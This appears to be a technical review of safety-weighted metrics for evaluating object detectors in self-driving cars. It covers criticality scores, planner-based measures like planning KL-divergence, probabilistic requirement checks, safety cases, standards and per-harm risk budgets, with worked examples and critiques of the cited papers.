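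Criticality is now a value between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. It depends mainly on the time to collision (TTC), the number of seconds until the car and the object would meet if both continued as they are:

Criticality = 1 / (1 + e^(3 × (TTC − 2.5)))

This gives 0.99 at 1 second, 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and 0.01 at 4 seconds. Similar formulas cover near misses and vehicles approaching from behind, and the highest result counts. The near-miss formula can be very cautious because it uses either the time or the distance of closest approach, whichever gives the higher value. A car that will be at its closest in 1 second gets 0.99 even if it passes 50 metres away.

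Pedestrians can change direction at any moment, so EPSM surrounds each one with a circle and sets criticality to 1 if the car is inside it. The circle's radius in metres is four times the pedestrian's speed in metres per second, or 5.6 metres at a walking pace of 1.4 m/s. A car at 50 km/h covers that distance in 0.4 seconds. The radius is zero for someone standing still at the kerb. It is uncertain how well any such formula finds the critical objects. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, by the same group, found that TTC and RSS missed most of them.

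Severity comes from statistical models of real accidents. For collisions between vehicles, the model uses relative speed and the direction of impact. For pedestrians, it uses the car's speed and the pedestrian's age:

| 40-year-old pedestrian hit at | Probability of death | Probability of serious injury | Severity in EPSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 1% | 34% | about 0.27 |
| 50 km/h | 5% | 80% | 0.64 |
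| 80 km/h | 84% | 99.8% | 0.94 |

Age makes a considerable difference. At 50 km/h, the same model gives an 80-year-old a 29 per cent probability of death.

The conversion from probability to severity is harder to accept. Gamerdinger and colleagues predict an injury only if its probability is at least half, so they treat the collision at 30 km/h as harmless to the pedestrian despite a one-in-three chance of serious injury. If that pedestrian were the only object in the scene and the detector missed him at close range, the object score would be about 0.73, which EPSM grades as "good", with a low risk of damage to the bodywork.

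The object score combines all objects as follows:

S_obj = 1 − (16w₀ + 4w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + …) / (16c₀ + 4c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …)

Here c is an object's criticality and w is its criticality times its severity. For an object that the detector found, w has to be 0, or else a perfect detector could not score 1. The most dangerous miss counts 16 times, the second 4 times and all others once. (The paper describes the order as increasing, which would give the factor of 16 to the least dangerous object, but that contradicts its stated aim.)

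For example, if a detector misses a pedestrian with a criticality of 1 and a severity of 0.8, and detects two cars with criticalities of 0.5 and 0.2, its score is 1 − 12.8/18.2, or 0.30. Without the factors of 16 and 4, it would be 0.53. The factors therefore stop two good detections from offsetting much of one dangerous miss, although enough detected objects in dense traffic can still reduce the miss's effect on the score.

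The sum covers only real objects, so false alarms do not lower the object score. Geissler and colleagues' rule has the same weakness. The 2020 metric at least subtracted false alarms in MODA.

EPSM then combines the object score with a score for how well the software detects the lane. The lane score depends on how far ahead the software detects the lane, how far the detected centre line is from the true one, and how fast the car would hit oncoming traffic if it followed the wrong line. A power mean combines the two:

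S = 1 − (((1 − S_obj)⁵ + (1 − S_lane)⁵) / 2)^(1/5)

The fifth power makes the combined score depend mostly on the worse of the two scores. An object score of 0.9 and a lane score of 0.3 give 0.39, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.6. This improves on the 2020 weighted sum, in which good tracking could make up for bad detection.

The final adjustment is for cases where the two tasks affect each other. If the software misplaces the lane so that it runs onto the pavement, and the detector has missed a pedestrian there, the car may drive towards that person. EPSM therefore lowers the score, by more if the collision is closer in time. If the lane is correct and the missed object is in the next lane, EPSM raises the score slightly because the car will probably stay clear of it. A score for the detector alone could not include this effect, but including it means that EPSM's final score no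 longer measures only the detector, so two cars with the same detector and different lane software will get different scores.

### What the test of EPSM found

Gamerdinger and colleagues tested EPSM on 159 simulated scenarios from a dataset called DeepAccident, with 4,995 frames in all. In every scenario the car collides with another road user. They compared the scores with the ordinary measures, including F1, the F-score that weights precision and recall equally:

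| | Mean | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 for objects | 0.974 | 0.800 | 1.000 |
| Object score in EPSM | 0.697 | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Lane score in EPSM | 0.542 | 0.000 | 0.998 |
| Final EPSM score | 0.552 | 0.012 | 0.985 |
| 2020 safety metric | 0.510 | 0.000 | 0.900 |

In one scene, the car approaches a junction while another vehicle comes from the left on a collision course, and the detector misses that vehicle. Over 28 frames the object score falls from 0.74 to 0.04, while F1 stays between 0.76 and 0.93 because the detector still finds most of the other objects. An engineer who sorted thousands of frames by object score would find this failure quickly, but could easily overlook it using F1.

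Gamerdinger and colleagues generated the detections for this test with a statistical model of a lidar sensor, not a real detector. In the model, the chance of finding an object depends on its distance, and they added random errors to the size or direction of the boxes. They produced the lane detections in a similar way. This let them create dangerous misses on purpose and see how the score changed, and they maintain that EPSM works equally well with real detectors. But the test could only confirm that the formula gives low scores to the errors its designers consider dangerous. It did not compare detectors, and the collisions were part of the scenarios from the start, so the results do not show whether a car with a higher score would have fewer collisions.

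Gamerdinger and colleagues accept that ordinary measures and safety scores agree in most scenarios, and base their case on those where the two disagree. They also repeat the 2020 warning that the score cannot guarantee an autonomous vehicle's safety.

### Two numbers instead of one

Ceccarelli and Montecchi agree that an object's criticality should determine how much it counts, but they think safety should not be the only target, because a detector could achieve it by raising many false alarms. They therefore measure safety, the absence of catastrophic consequences, separately from reliability, the ability to continue the drive without needless interruptions.

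They calculate criticality from the object's current distance, the distance at which it will pass the car and the time until then. Each of these contributes a value that falls from 1 to 0 as the distance or time x approaches a limit chosen by the user:

κ = 1 − (x / limit)²

The three values combine so that a high value in any one of them is enough to make the total high:

κ = 1 − (1 − κ₁) × (1 − κ₂) × (1 − κ₃)

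In a scene from nuScenes, with limits of 30 metres, 20 metres and 8 seconds, a detector missed several cars. The one right beside the vehicle had a criticality of 0.98, and one within 30 metres but heading elsewhere had 0.60. Those farther away and not on a collision course had 0.

Two measures then take the place of recall and precision:

Safety-weighted recall = Σκ′(found) / (Σκ(found) + Σκ(missed))

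Reliability-weighted precision = Σκ(found) / (Σκ′(found) + Σκ′(false alarms))

κ is the true criticality of an object, and κ′ is the value that follows from the position and speed that the detector reported. Both measures have an upper limit of 1. Mixing the true and reported values has the advantage that a detector also loses points for getting an object's speed or position badly wrong, but it can conceal a miss. Suppose a detector finds a car with a true criticality of 0.5, reports it as 0.9, and misses another car with a criticality of 0.4. Safety-weighted recall is 0.9 / (0.5 + 0.4), which is a perfect 1. Reliability-weighted precision is only 0.5 / 0.9, or 0.56, so anyone who looks at both will notice that something is wrong.

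The two scores are also more useful than a total for deciding where to use a detector. Ceccarelli and Montecchi suggest that a detector with very good reliability-weighted precision could be safe on a motorway with little traffic, but should not be used in cities if its safety-weighted recall is poor, because cars there can approach from almost any direction.

They do produce a single number for ranking, by calculating average precision from the two new measures instead of the usual ones. They tested it on nine detectors, counting only cars, with 1,500 combinations of the three limits. When a box had to be within 0.5 metres of the car's true centre to match, 567 combinations ranked the detectors differently from ordinary average precision. With a matching limit of 4 metres, 1,425 did. But the differences at the top were small. In one of the combinations that changed the ranking most, the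 new winner scored 0.7903 and the old one 0.7895.

The model has no term for injury, so a cyclist and a lorry with the same position and speed get the same criticality. Ceccarelli and Montecchi say their analysis is not meant to prove that any of the nine detectors is safe.

In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) go further in separating missed objects from false alarms. They object that the earlier measures record whether the detector missed an important object but not how hard the car would have to brake as a result. They measure each kind of error in units with a physical meaning, which a score of 0.55 lacks. For each missed object, they calculate the hardest braking the car would have needed at any moment while the object went undetected, in m/s². For each false alarm, they calculate how much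 speed the car would lose by braking for it, in m/s.

For cars in nuScenes, BEVFusion, which uses lidar and cameras, caused far less false braking than the lidar detector CenterPoint, with a total of 4,723 m/s against 39,955 m/s. But it did worse on missed cars, with a total braking demand of 9,766 m/s² against 8,247 m/s² for CenterPoint. A single total could hide this difference, and merging the figures into one score would again require a weight for each kind of error.

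The comparison is not entirely fair, because Kaul and colleagues used a confidence threshold of 0.1 for both systems instead of tuning it for each. Their program also has no information about lane positions, and about 90 per cent of the missed cars it rated as critical were not in the vehicle's path. They recommend using the figures to find errors worth a closer look, and explicitly not to certify safety.

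All these scores rest on the assumption that a car drives more safely if its detector finds the objects that a formula rates as critical. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024) conceded in *Object criticality for safer navigation* that there was still little evidence for this, and that earlier work, including their own, had rarely tested it on the planner.

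## The case for scoring errors by their effect on driving

Failing to detect a pedestrian causes harm only if the car then hits her, and a false alarm matters only if the car brakes or swerves in response. Some researchers conclude that a safety score should be based on the car's planned or actual driving, because hand-set weights for class, distance or speed are only a guess at what the car will do.

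Scoring errors by their effect on driving also lets an evaluator compare errors of different kinds. Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, ask how a speed error of 5 m/s compares with a box that is 25 per cent too large. There is no obvious way to weight the two, but an evaluator can give each error to a planner and compare the resulting plans. Li and Yang also criticise an earlier measure that reduces an error's weight with the cube of the object's distance from the car, whether the object is ahead or behind.

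The most direct way to test how a detector's errors affect driving would be to run it in a complete self-driving car. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, explain that this is difficult because failures are so rare that a road test needs a vast number of miles, no two drives are alike, and the simulators of the time gave biased estimates. They propose running a planner on recorded drives instead.

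### Planning KL-divergence

Philion and colleagues call their score planning KL-divergence (PKL). It requires a planner, so they trained a neural network on about 1.2 million trajectories of cars in nuScenes. The network learned to predict where a car would go next, given a map and the objects around it over the past two seconds. It divides the surroundings into about 66,000 squares, each 30 centimetres wide, and estimates the probability that the car will be in each square at every quarter of a second over the next four seconds.

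The evaluator runs this planner twice on the same scene, first with the true objects and then with the objects that the detector reported. This produces two sets of probabilities, P and Q, for each moment t. The score measures how far Q departs from P:

PKL = Σₜ D(Pₜ ‖ Qₜ)

D(P ‖ Q) = Σₓ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

The first sum runs over the moments and the second over the squares x. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A perfect detector scores 0, and there is no upper limit. Ceccarelli and Montecchi note that evaluators calculate PKL for each sample in a dataset and report the mean and median.

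In a simplified example with invented probabilities, a pedestrian is crossing ahead, and the map has only three possible positions two seconds from now.

| Position of the car | All true objects | Pedestrian missed | Parked car behind missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped before the crossing | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.78 |
| Rolling up to the crossing | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Past the crossing | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
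| Divergence | 0 | 2.08 | 0.001 |

For the missed pedestrian, the sum is 0.80 × ln(0.80/0.05) + 0.15 × ln(0.15/0.15) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.80), or 2.22 + 0 − 0.14 = 2.08. This miss scores more than a thousand times worse on PKL than the missed parked car, without anyone having to set a weight for pedestrians or for objects behind the car.

### Which errors PKL penalises

Philion and colleagues checked whether a planner trained only to imitate drivers would produce sensible penalties. They removed five vehicles at a time from nuScenes scenes. PKL got worse when the missing vehicles were closer or faster, while the nuScenes detection score stayed roughly the same. They also used PKL to rank scenes processed by MEGVII, then a leading lidar detector. In the worst scene, a false alarm directly in front of the car made a truck ahead appear to be reversing, so the planner expected to stop. In the best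 scene, MEGVII reported several pedestrians who weren't there, but the errors made no difference because the car was waiting at a traffic light.

They then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, which of two sets of errors in the same scene was more dangerous. They used 75 scenes in which PKL and the nuScenes detection score disagreed. Of the 730 answers, 79 per cent agreed with PKL. This is decent evidence that PKL is closer to common sense than the nuScenes score is. But the workers had no special knowledge of driving software, and comments such as "Herbie runs into an object" (Herbie was the car) suggest that some misunderstood the task. Agreement with their judgement also doesn't show that PKL predicts how a car drives.

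Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020), in *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, calculated PKL for every detector submitted to the nuScenes challenge. The PKL ranking was close to the mAP ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 means identical rankings). Among detectors with an mAP above 0.45, the correlation was only 0.47. Almost any measure can separate good detectors from very poor ones, so PKL would mainly affect the choice among good ones, which is the choice a manufacturer faces. The low correlation doesn't show that PKL's ranking is better.

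PKL also needs a confidence threshold, since the planner receives a fixed set of boxes. Guo and colleagues varied the threshold for cars and got these median scores for two lidar detectors (lower is better):

| Threshold for cars | MEGVII | Noah |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 2.61 | 3.60 |

Which detector scores better depends on the threshold, so a fair comparison using PKL, like one using a weighted confusion score, requires tuned thresholds. A developer can also use a table of scores at different thresholds to choose which threshold to use.

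### A changed plan can be harmless

In the reverse of the pedestrian example, the crossing is empty but the detector reports someone on it. The planner's probabilities change from 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80 to 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and the divergence is again 2.08. PKL therefore gives the same score to driving into a pedestrian as to stopping at an empty crossing. Swapping P and Q generally changes the divergence, so the two scores aren't always equal, but the formula contains no term for harm.

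Li and Yang illustrate this objection with traffic cones. In one of their cases, a cone that doesn't exist forces the car into a long detour. In another, an error changes the car's course only slightly, but the car hits a real cone. The second result is much worse, even though the plan changes far less. They also describe a car that passes between two false cones without altering its path. Comparing final plans would not reveal this error, although the planner had to accept what it calculated to be a narrow gap.

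Li and Yang propose scoring a detection error by how far it changes the planner's comparison between possible actions. Many planners give each action a utility, a number for how good its result would be, and pick the action with the highest expected utility. In their example, a car can drive on or brake hard to a stop. Hitting a cone has a utility of −10, braking has −5, and driving past the cone has 0. The cone is really at the side of the road, so driving on is better by 5 points. If the detector places the cone in the car's path, driving on comes out 5 points worse and the car brakes unnecessarily. An error that moved the cone a little further towards the edge of the road would not change the comparison.

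This answers the objection to PKL, but it brings back the hand-set weights. If hitting the cone had a utility of −4 instead of −10, the planner would drive on in both cases, so the same detection error would not change its choice. The engineers who set the planner's utilities therefore decide how bad each error is. Li and Yang mention on their code page that the range of the score depends on the utility function, so two companies with different planners can't compare their totals directly.

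PKL scores also depend on the planner. *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021) points out that when PKL gets worse, it is difficult to tell whether the detector or the planner is responsible, since a better planner might cope with the same errors. During development, a manufacturer can reasonably accept this if its detector only ever has to work with its own planner, but an update to the planner can then change the detector's score even when the detector has not changed.

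Any weakness of the planner becomes a weakness of the score. Philion and colleagues' planner put its highest probability on the correct square only 19 per cent of the time, and its best guess was on average 1.27 metres off. They claim only that it is good enough to show which errors matter. It receives objects as shapes on a map without their classes, so labelling a pedestrian as a cyclist does not affect the score if the box is right, although a weighted confusion score would count that error. The planner also has no destination. Guo and colleagues note that at a junction it may be unable to determine whether to turn left or right, and they suggest adding the route.

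Some researchers have tried to score errors by their effect on planning without running a planner. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) leaves out hidden objects and rejects a match if the detector places the object's nearest surface more than 0.5 metres too far away. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* also uses simple geometric rules. Such scores are easy to reproduce, but the half-metre margin is another hand-set rule, and it stays the same whatever the car is about to do.

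### Errors that cancel out in one scene

A score based on the plan also depends heavily on what else is happening in the scene. Guo and colleagues found that MEGVII's median PKL was 0.77 overall but 0.13 when the car was standing still. The detector's mAP was slightly lower at a standstill, so PKL fell because the planner had little to decide, not because detection improved.

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, describe a related effect. If two objects each require hard braking, removing either one leaves the action unchanged, but removing both may change it. PKL would therefore barely penalise a detector that misses one of two pedestrians walking side by side. The car would probably have stopped anyway, so the score is right for that scene. But the detector may also miss the same pedestrian walking alone, and an evaluator who looks only at changed plans won't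 find out until such a scene appears in the data.

Pham and colleagues avoid the problem by using the planner's current action to choose what to check. While the car drives, their program adds imaginary objects to the planner's input and finds the places where one would change the action. Philion and colleagues had already used imaginary false alarms to map where errors would disturb the plan. Pham's program then runs the detector at higher resolution only in those places and around the objects on which the current action depends, including both of the pedestrians in the example. On three datasets, this led to the same braking action as running the detector on the whole image at the higher resolution in about 98 per cent of frames, using about a quarter of the pixels. The low-resolution detector alone matched that action in 79 to 93 per cent. The result supports the idea that a planner can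 be used to identify where detection matters, at least for simple braking decisions.

### From a confusion matrix to a probability

PKL has no natural unit, and nobody can say whether 0.77 is good enough for a public road. Badithela and colleagues calculate something easier to interpret, the probability that the car meets a stated requirement. They start from an ordinary confusion matrix:

| What is on the pavement | Reported as pedestrian | Reported as other object | Reported as empty |
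|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| Other object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| Nothing | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

The car drives along a road of 65 cells, and a pedestrian may be on the pavement beside cell 57. The car must stop in cell 56 if a pedestrian is there, and must not stop in that cell otherwise. It must never stop in an earlier cell. Badithela and colleagues write these requirements in linear temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always be true, what must eventually be true, and what must stay true until something else happens.

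At every time step, the detector reports a label and the controller acts on it. For "pedestrian", the controller brakes to stop in cell 56. For "other object", it slows to one cell per step, and for "empty", it accelerates to the maximum speed. The speed can change by only one unit at a time. The matrix gives the probability of each label, and the controller determines the car's next speed and position from the label. Together they form a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present one. A program then adds up the probabilities of all sequences that meet the requirement.

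When a pedestrian is on the pavement and the car's maximum speed is 1, the car can stop in one step, so only the last label before the crossing matters. The car therefore stops correctly with a probability of 10/15, or 67 per cent.

A car that starts at a speed of 10 needs ten steps to stop and has no room to spare. In each of the first nine steps, either "pedestrian" or "other object" will do, because both make the car slow down, and their combined probability is 12/15. In the tenth step only "pedestrian" will do. The probability of stopping is (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, which is about 9 per cent. (The paper prints 0.895, but the product is 0.089.)

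The detector is the same in both cases, but the difference in speed lowers the probability of a correct stop from 67 to 9 per cent. Reporting the pedestrian as another object does no harm in the first nine steps but makes the car fail in the tenth. A fixed weight for each confusion leaves out this difference.

A lower maximum speed makes the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but also more likely to stop needlessly for another object, such as a litter bin. If the pavement holds such an object and the maximum speed is 1, the car correctly drives on with a probability of 13/15, or 87 per cent. At a higher maximum speed this probability rises, because a few wrong labels are no longer enough to stop the car.

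Badithela and colleagues note that the results for the different cases can be combined into one overall probability if the exposure to each is known. Suppose the pavement holds a pedestrian 10 per cent of the time, another object 20 per cent of the time, and nothing the rest of the time. At a maximum speed of 1, the car meets its requirements with a probability of 0.1 × 0.67 + 0.2 × 0.87 + 0.7 × 0.80, or 80 per cent. But that total gives driving past a pedestrian the same weight as stopping for nothing, and safety scores were supposed to replace such equal weighting. The separate probabilities are much more useful for deciding on release, because each can have its own limit.

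The calculation also assumes that the detector's errors are independent from one step to the next, but real detectors often fail repeatedly on the same person, for example because of dark clothing. If the detector repeated its first label at every step, the fast car would have a 67 per cent chance of stopping, instead of 9 per cent. The assumption can also make a car look too safe. If a car had ten chances to recognise a pedestrian and needed only one, independent errors would give a success rate of over 99.99 per cent, while repeated errors would again give 67 per cent. The model also uses the same matrix at every distance, and in the model nothing on the pavement moves. Badithela and colleagues call their results preliminary and leave moving surroundings to future work.

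### DaVoS

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DaVoS*, propose a single score for the whole vehicle that also includes its reaction time. They argue that developers lack one number, based on physics, that reflects both the car's safety margin and its delays. DaVoS has five inputs:

- the distance along the planned path to the first predicted conflict, D
- the car's current speed, S
- its current acceleration, a, which is negative when it brakes
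- the delay between an observation and a change in the car's motion, o
- a description of how much the other four vary under the present conditions, which determines how much safety margin to add to each

What counts as a conflict is up to the user. It might be an overlap between the two vehicles' outlines or a gap of less than 50 metres. The program first calculates how far the car will travel before a new decision can take effect, which is S × o + ½ × a × o² unless the car brakes to a stop within that time. It subtracts this from D to get the slack M, and converts the slack into a score between 0 and 100:

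Score = 100 / (1 + e^(−M/d₀))

A car travelling at 20 m/s with a delay of 0.6 seconds covers 12 metres before it can react. If the conflict is 60 metres ahead, that leaves 48 metres of slack. The score then depends on the constant d₀, which sets the scale. It is 62 with the 100 metres that He and colleagues use in their examples, and would be 92 with 20 metres. They insist that comparisons are meaningful only if everyone uses the same scenarios, definitions and constants.

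Including the delay is an improvement over measures that ignore computing time. At 30 m/s, a car with a delay of 1 second travels 24 metres further before reacting than one with a delay of 0.2 seconds. He and colleagues illustrate the score with two invented motorway scenes. In one, another car moves into the lane 65 metres ahead. DaVoS falls before this happens because the car's software has predicted the manoeuvre, while a simple time to collision does not reflect the manoeuvre until the other car is in the lane.

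When no conflict is expected, however, a faster car can get a higher score, though few people would call it safer. In this case, the program sets D to the distance the car plans to cover within its planning horizon, which is 8 seconds in the examples. With a delay of 0.6 seconds and no acceleration, a car travelling at 30 m/s on a clear road scores 90, one travelling at 10 m/s scores 68, and a stationary one scores 50.

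DaVoS is also unsuitable as a score for an object detector, at least in this form. It measures the car's margin according to the car's own plan and predictions, without comparing them with the true objects. Suppose the car is doing 10 m/s and its present plan would bring it into conflict with a pedestrian after 20 metres. The score is 53 if the detector has found her, but rises to 68 if the detector has missed her and nothing else is in the way. He and colleagues acknowledge that the score can mislead if the planner or predictor leaves out relevant road users, and say it is not an absolute safety certificate. An evaluator could avoid this problem by keeping the car's plan and calculating D from the recorded positions of the true objects. The missed pedestrian would then lower the score.

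## The case for several measures and a safety argument

Weighted confusion is only one of the eight metrics that Cheng and colleagues proposed in 2018. They want a neural network to be correct, robust to distorted images, and interpretable, so that engineers can tell what it has learned. They also want its training data to be complete, meaning that the data cover all the important situations. Weighted confusion concerns only correctness. The other seven metrics are:

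| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Scenario coverage | The share of pairs of operating conditions that occur in the data |
| Neuron activation | The share of on-off combinations in small groups of neurons that the data have triggered |
| Activation pattern | How many images of one scenario activate an unusual number of neurons |
| Adversarial confidence loss | How much slight changes to an image reduce the network's confidence |
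| Performance degradation | How performance varies between scenarios |
| Interpretation precision | Whether the network relies on the object or on its surroundings |
| Occlusion sensitivity | How much of an object is so important that covering a small part of it could cause an error |

If the test data contain no rain, a detector can have an excellent weighted confusion score and still fail in rain. Scenario coverage makes this gap visible. Cheng and colleagues count pairs of conditions because the number of full combinations soon becomes unmanageable. With three kinds of weather, three road surfaces, and straight or curved roads, there are 21 pairs. A picture of a straight stone road in sunshine and one of a curved tarmac road in rain cover 6 of them, or 29 per cent. A third picture, of a curved muddy road under cloud, raises the figure to 43 per cent.

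Interpretation precision measures how far a network relies on the object itself rather than the background. The evaluator covers small parts of an image one at a time and records where this makes the network much less sure of the object. In one illustration, only five of the nine sensitive spots lie on the pedestrian, so the network relies partly on the background. Such a network might recognise people on pavements but miss someone walking along a motorway. More correct detections on pavements would raise its weighted score, but it could still miss the person on the motorway.

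Eight numbers aren't much better than one, though, if nobody knows which values are good enough. Cheng and colleagues set no limits for their metrics, and in 2018 they were still evaluating how useful the metrics were. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) describes a "fragmented landscape of metrics" and suggests it is unclear whether the methods could lead to an acceptable level of safety.

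### From a hazard to a miss rate

A safety case has to explain why a measured value is good enough, but this explanation is often missing. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, give as sample claims that a vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles and that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87 per cent of the images that contain them. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, object that the template doesn't explain how the detector's performance affects the crash rate.

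Their own template starts from a limit on crashes caused by perception errors and works down to the detector. For each hazard, they multiply three probabilities:

P(crash) = P(situation) × P(dangerous errors | situation) × P(crash | situation and dangerous errors)

The vertical bar means "given". In their example, a car approaches a stopped car at up to 40 km/h, and PointPillars looks for objects ten times a second. They found from physics and simulation that, in the worst case, the car will crash if it stops braking for 0.48 seconds, or five frames. A tracker keeps each detected object in memory until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. For a crash to happen, the detector therefore has to miss the stopped car in at least 14 frames of an approach that lasts up to 55 frames.

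Salay and colleagues then measured how often PointPillars missed the car ahead in KITTI, ignoring its errors on all other objects:

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Car ahead missed | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit at 99% confidence | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | 0.00001 | 0.002 |

They use the upper limits instead of the measured rates, to allow for the small samples. When they account for how common crowded scenes are, the probability of 14 or more misses is about 1 in 10,000 per approach. They cautiously assume that every such sequence ends in a crash and that the car meets a stopped car at every junction, once every 500 metres. This gives an upper bound of about one crash every 5,000 kilometres, which is far too high for a release.

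The calculation is still useful because, unlike a weighted confusion score, it shows where the evidence is weak. Crowded scenes account for 89 per cent of the bound, although PointPillars missed slightly fewer cars in them, because 67 frames leave the true miss rate very uncertain. If more test frames brought the upper limit for crowded scenes down to 6.7 per cent too, the bound would fall by 88 per cent without any change to the detector.

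Salay and colleagues make one assumption that is not cautious. Like Badithela and colleagues, they treat misses in successive frames as independent, although they admit that a detector may miss an unusual car in every frame. If only one stopped car in 1,000 were of a kind that the detector never finds, the probability of at least 14 misses would be ten times their bound.

Each hazard also needs its own count of errors. For a left turn across traffic, the relevant errors are missed oncoming cars and wrong estimates of their position or speed, while the car straight ahead may not matter. Counting errors separately for each hazard is a lot of work. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) recommends separate reliability measures for classification, localisation, detection timing and tracking, but develops the argument only for classification.

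### What the standards require

The relevant standards include ISO 21448, on hazards that arise although nothing is broken, ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, and UL 4600, on the safety of autonomous products. Feifel (2025), in *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, gives an example of the hazards ISO 21448 covers. He added speckled noise to a street scene, and the detector no longer found the pedestrian right in front of the car. The failure came from the network's sensitivity to the noise, not from a software bug or a computer fault.

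Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, express safety under ISO 21448 as a condition on a probability:

P(output meets its safety requirement, within the operational design domain) ≥ acceptance criterion

This requirement concerns what happens in service, and engineers can only estimate from metrics on test data whether it will be met. ISO 21448 does not seem to prescribe which metrics to use. In an interview on the website of UL, the safety organisation behind UL 4600, an expert recommends first checking whether a metric helps to show that the vehicle will meet its acceptance criteria, and proposing new metrics if it doesn't. This advice suggests that ISO 21448 does not set a fixed score. According to *Safe AI* (2022), UL 4600 sets requirements for assurance cases, which are safety cases extended to properties other than safety.

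A manufacturer therefore has to justify its choice of metrics, however many it uses. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) observe that it is often unclear how metrics relate to safety requirements, which target values are suitable, and how much confidence the results deserve. Feifel also regards the application of ISO 21448 to perception as an open question.

### How much a recall figure proves

Herd and Burton tested how far engineers can trust a single good result. They trained a network to classify German traffic signs and examined how well it recognised construction signs, at which a motorway autopilot would have to return control to the driver. The network recognised 470 of 480, a recall of 98 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval, which accounts only for sample size, runs from 95.6 to 99.1 per cent.

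They then allowed for other doubts using Subjective Logic, a method that divides a total of 1 into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With two units added to the total for prior ignorance, the belief that the network recognises a construction sign is 470/482, or 0.975, and the disbelief is 10/482, or 0.021. The remaining 0.004 is uncertainty. If the evidence is given a trust of only 0.9, the method multiplies belief and disbelief by 0.9 and adds the remainder to uncertainty.

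| Doubts included | Lower limit for recall |
|---|---|
| Sample size | 95.6% |
| Also the reliability of the network's confidence values | 94% |
| Also test data that cover 99% of the combinations of conditions | 91% |
| Also test data that cover only 90% of them | 70% |

The first two rows come from measurements, but Herd and Burton assumed the coverage figures to see how sensitive the result is, so the drop to 70 per cent is not a measured effect. They acknowledge that further tests must show how well the method captures the real statistical uncertainty. But the method is more sensible than a weighted sum of recall and coverage, because a high value of one can't make up for a low value of the other.

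*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) applies the same approach to a traffic cone detector. The detector found 2,334 of 2,440 cones, a recall of 95.66 per cent. This recall supports only one claim in the safety argument, about the model's performance, and the method adds further uncertainty because the quality of the dataset is not fully known.

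### A budget for each class of harm

Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, propose dividing the possible consequences of driving into classes, such as light injuries, severe injuries and deaths, and setting a maximum frequency for each. They then list the types of incident that could occur and estimate how much each type contributes to each class. The vehicle is acceptable only if

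Σₖ fⱼₖ < Fⱼ for every class j

Here fⱼₖ is how often incidents of type k lead to consequences of class j, and Fⱼ is the budget for that class. In one of their invented examples, 70 per cent of collisions with a pedestrian or cyclist at under 10 km/h cause light injuries and 30 per cent cause moderate ones. Of ten such collisions in a given period, seven would count against the budget for light injuries and three against the budget for moderate injuries.

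Other budgets limit events that injure nobody, such as passing close to a pedestrian at speed or forcing another driver to brake hard. A car that often brakes for false alarms could exceed such a budget even if it rarely hurts anyone.

Civil aviation already sets separate limits for failures of different severity. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) explains that a failure with minor effects may have an average probability of up to 1 in 1,000 per flight hour, and that the limit falls as the effects get worse. His example is a system that warns pilots of no-entry signs at airports. He divides up the limit for the whole system and arrives at 2 in 10,000 per flight for failures of the component that detects the signs. This component has 12 images in which to find each sign. He notes that even in aviation, current guidance doesn't explain how to turn such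 a limit into requirements for a neural network.

Warg and colleagues' budgets also apply to the whole vehicle, so a manufacturer must still work out the detector's share. Once it has a limit Lᵢ for each measure mᵢ of the detector's errors, the rule is:

Accept only if m₁ ≤ L₁, m₂ ≤ L₂, … and mₙ ≤ Lₙ

A score built from weighted confusions has only one limit:

Accept if w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ ≤ L

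### Passing the sum and failing a limit

Detector A from the earlier example, which had a weighted confusion score of 220, shows the difference. The limits below are invented. The limit for the sum is the score a detector would get if it only just met every separate limit.

| Error | Weight | Limit | Detector A | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian reported as background | 4 | 5 | 10 | No |
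| Vehicle reported as background | 3 | 30 | 20 | Yes |
| Pedestrian reported as vehicle | 2 | 20 | 10 | Yes |
| Background reported as pedestrian | 1 | 110 | 100 | Yes |
| Weighted sum | | 260 | 220 | Yes |

Detector A misses twice as many pedestrians as the limit allows, but still passes on the summed score. Its five extra missed pedestrians count 20 points against it, and its good results on vehicles alone count 30 points in its favour. Good results in one place offset bad results in another, which is called compensation.

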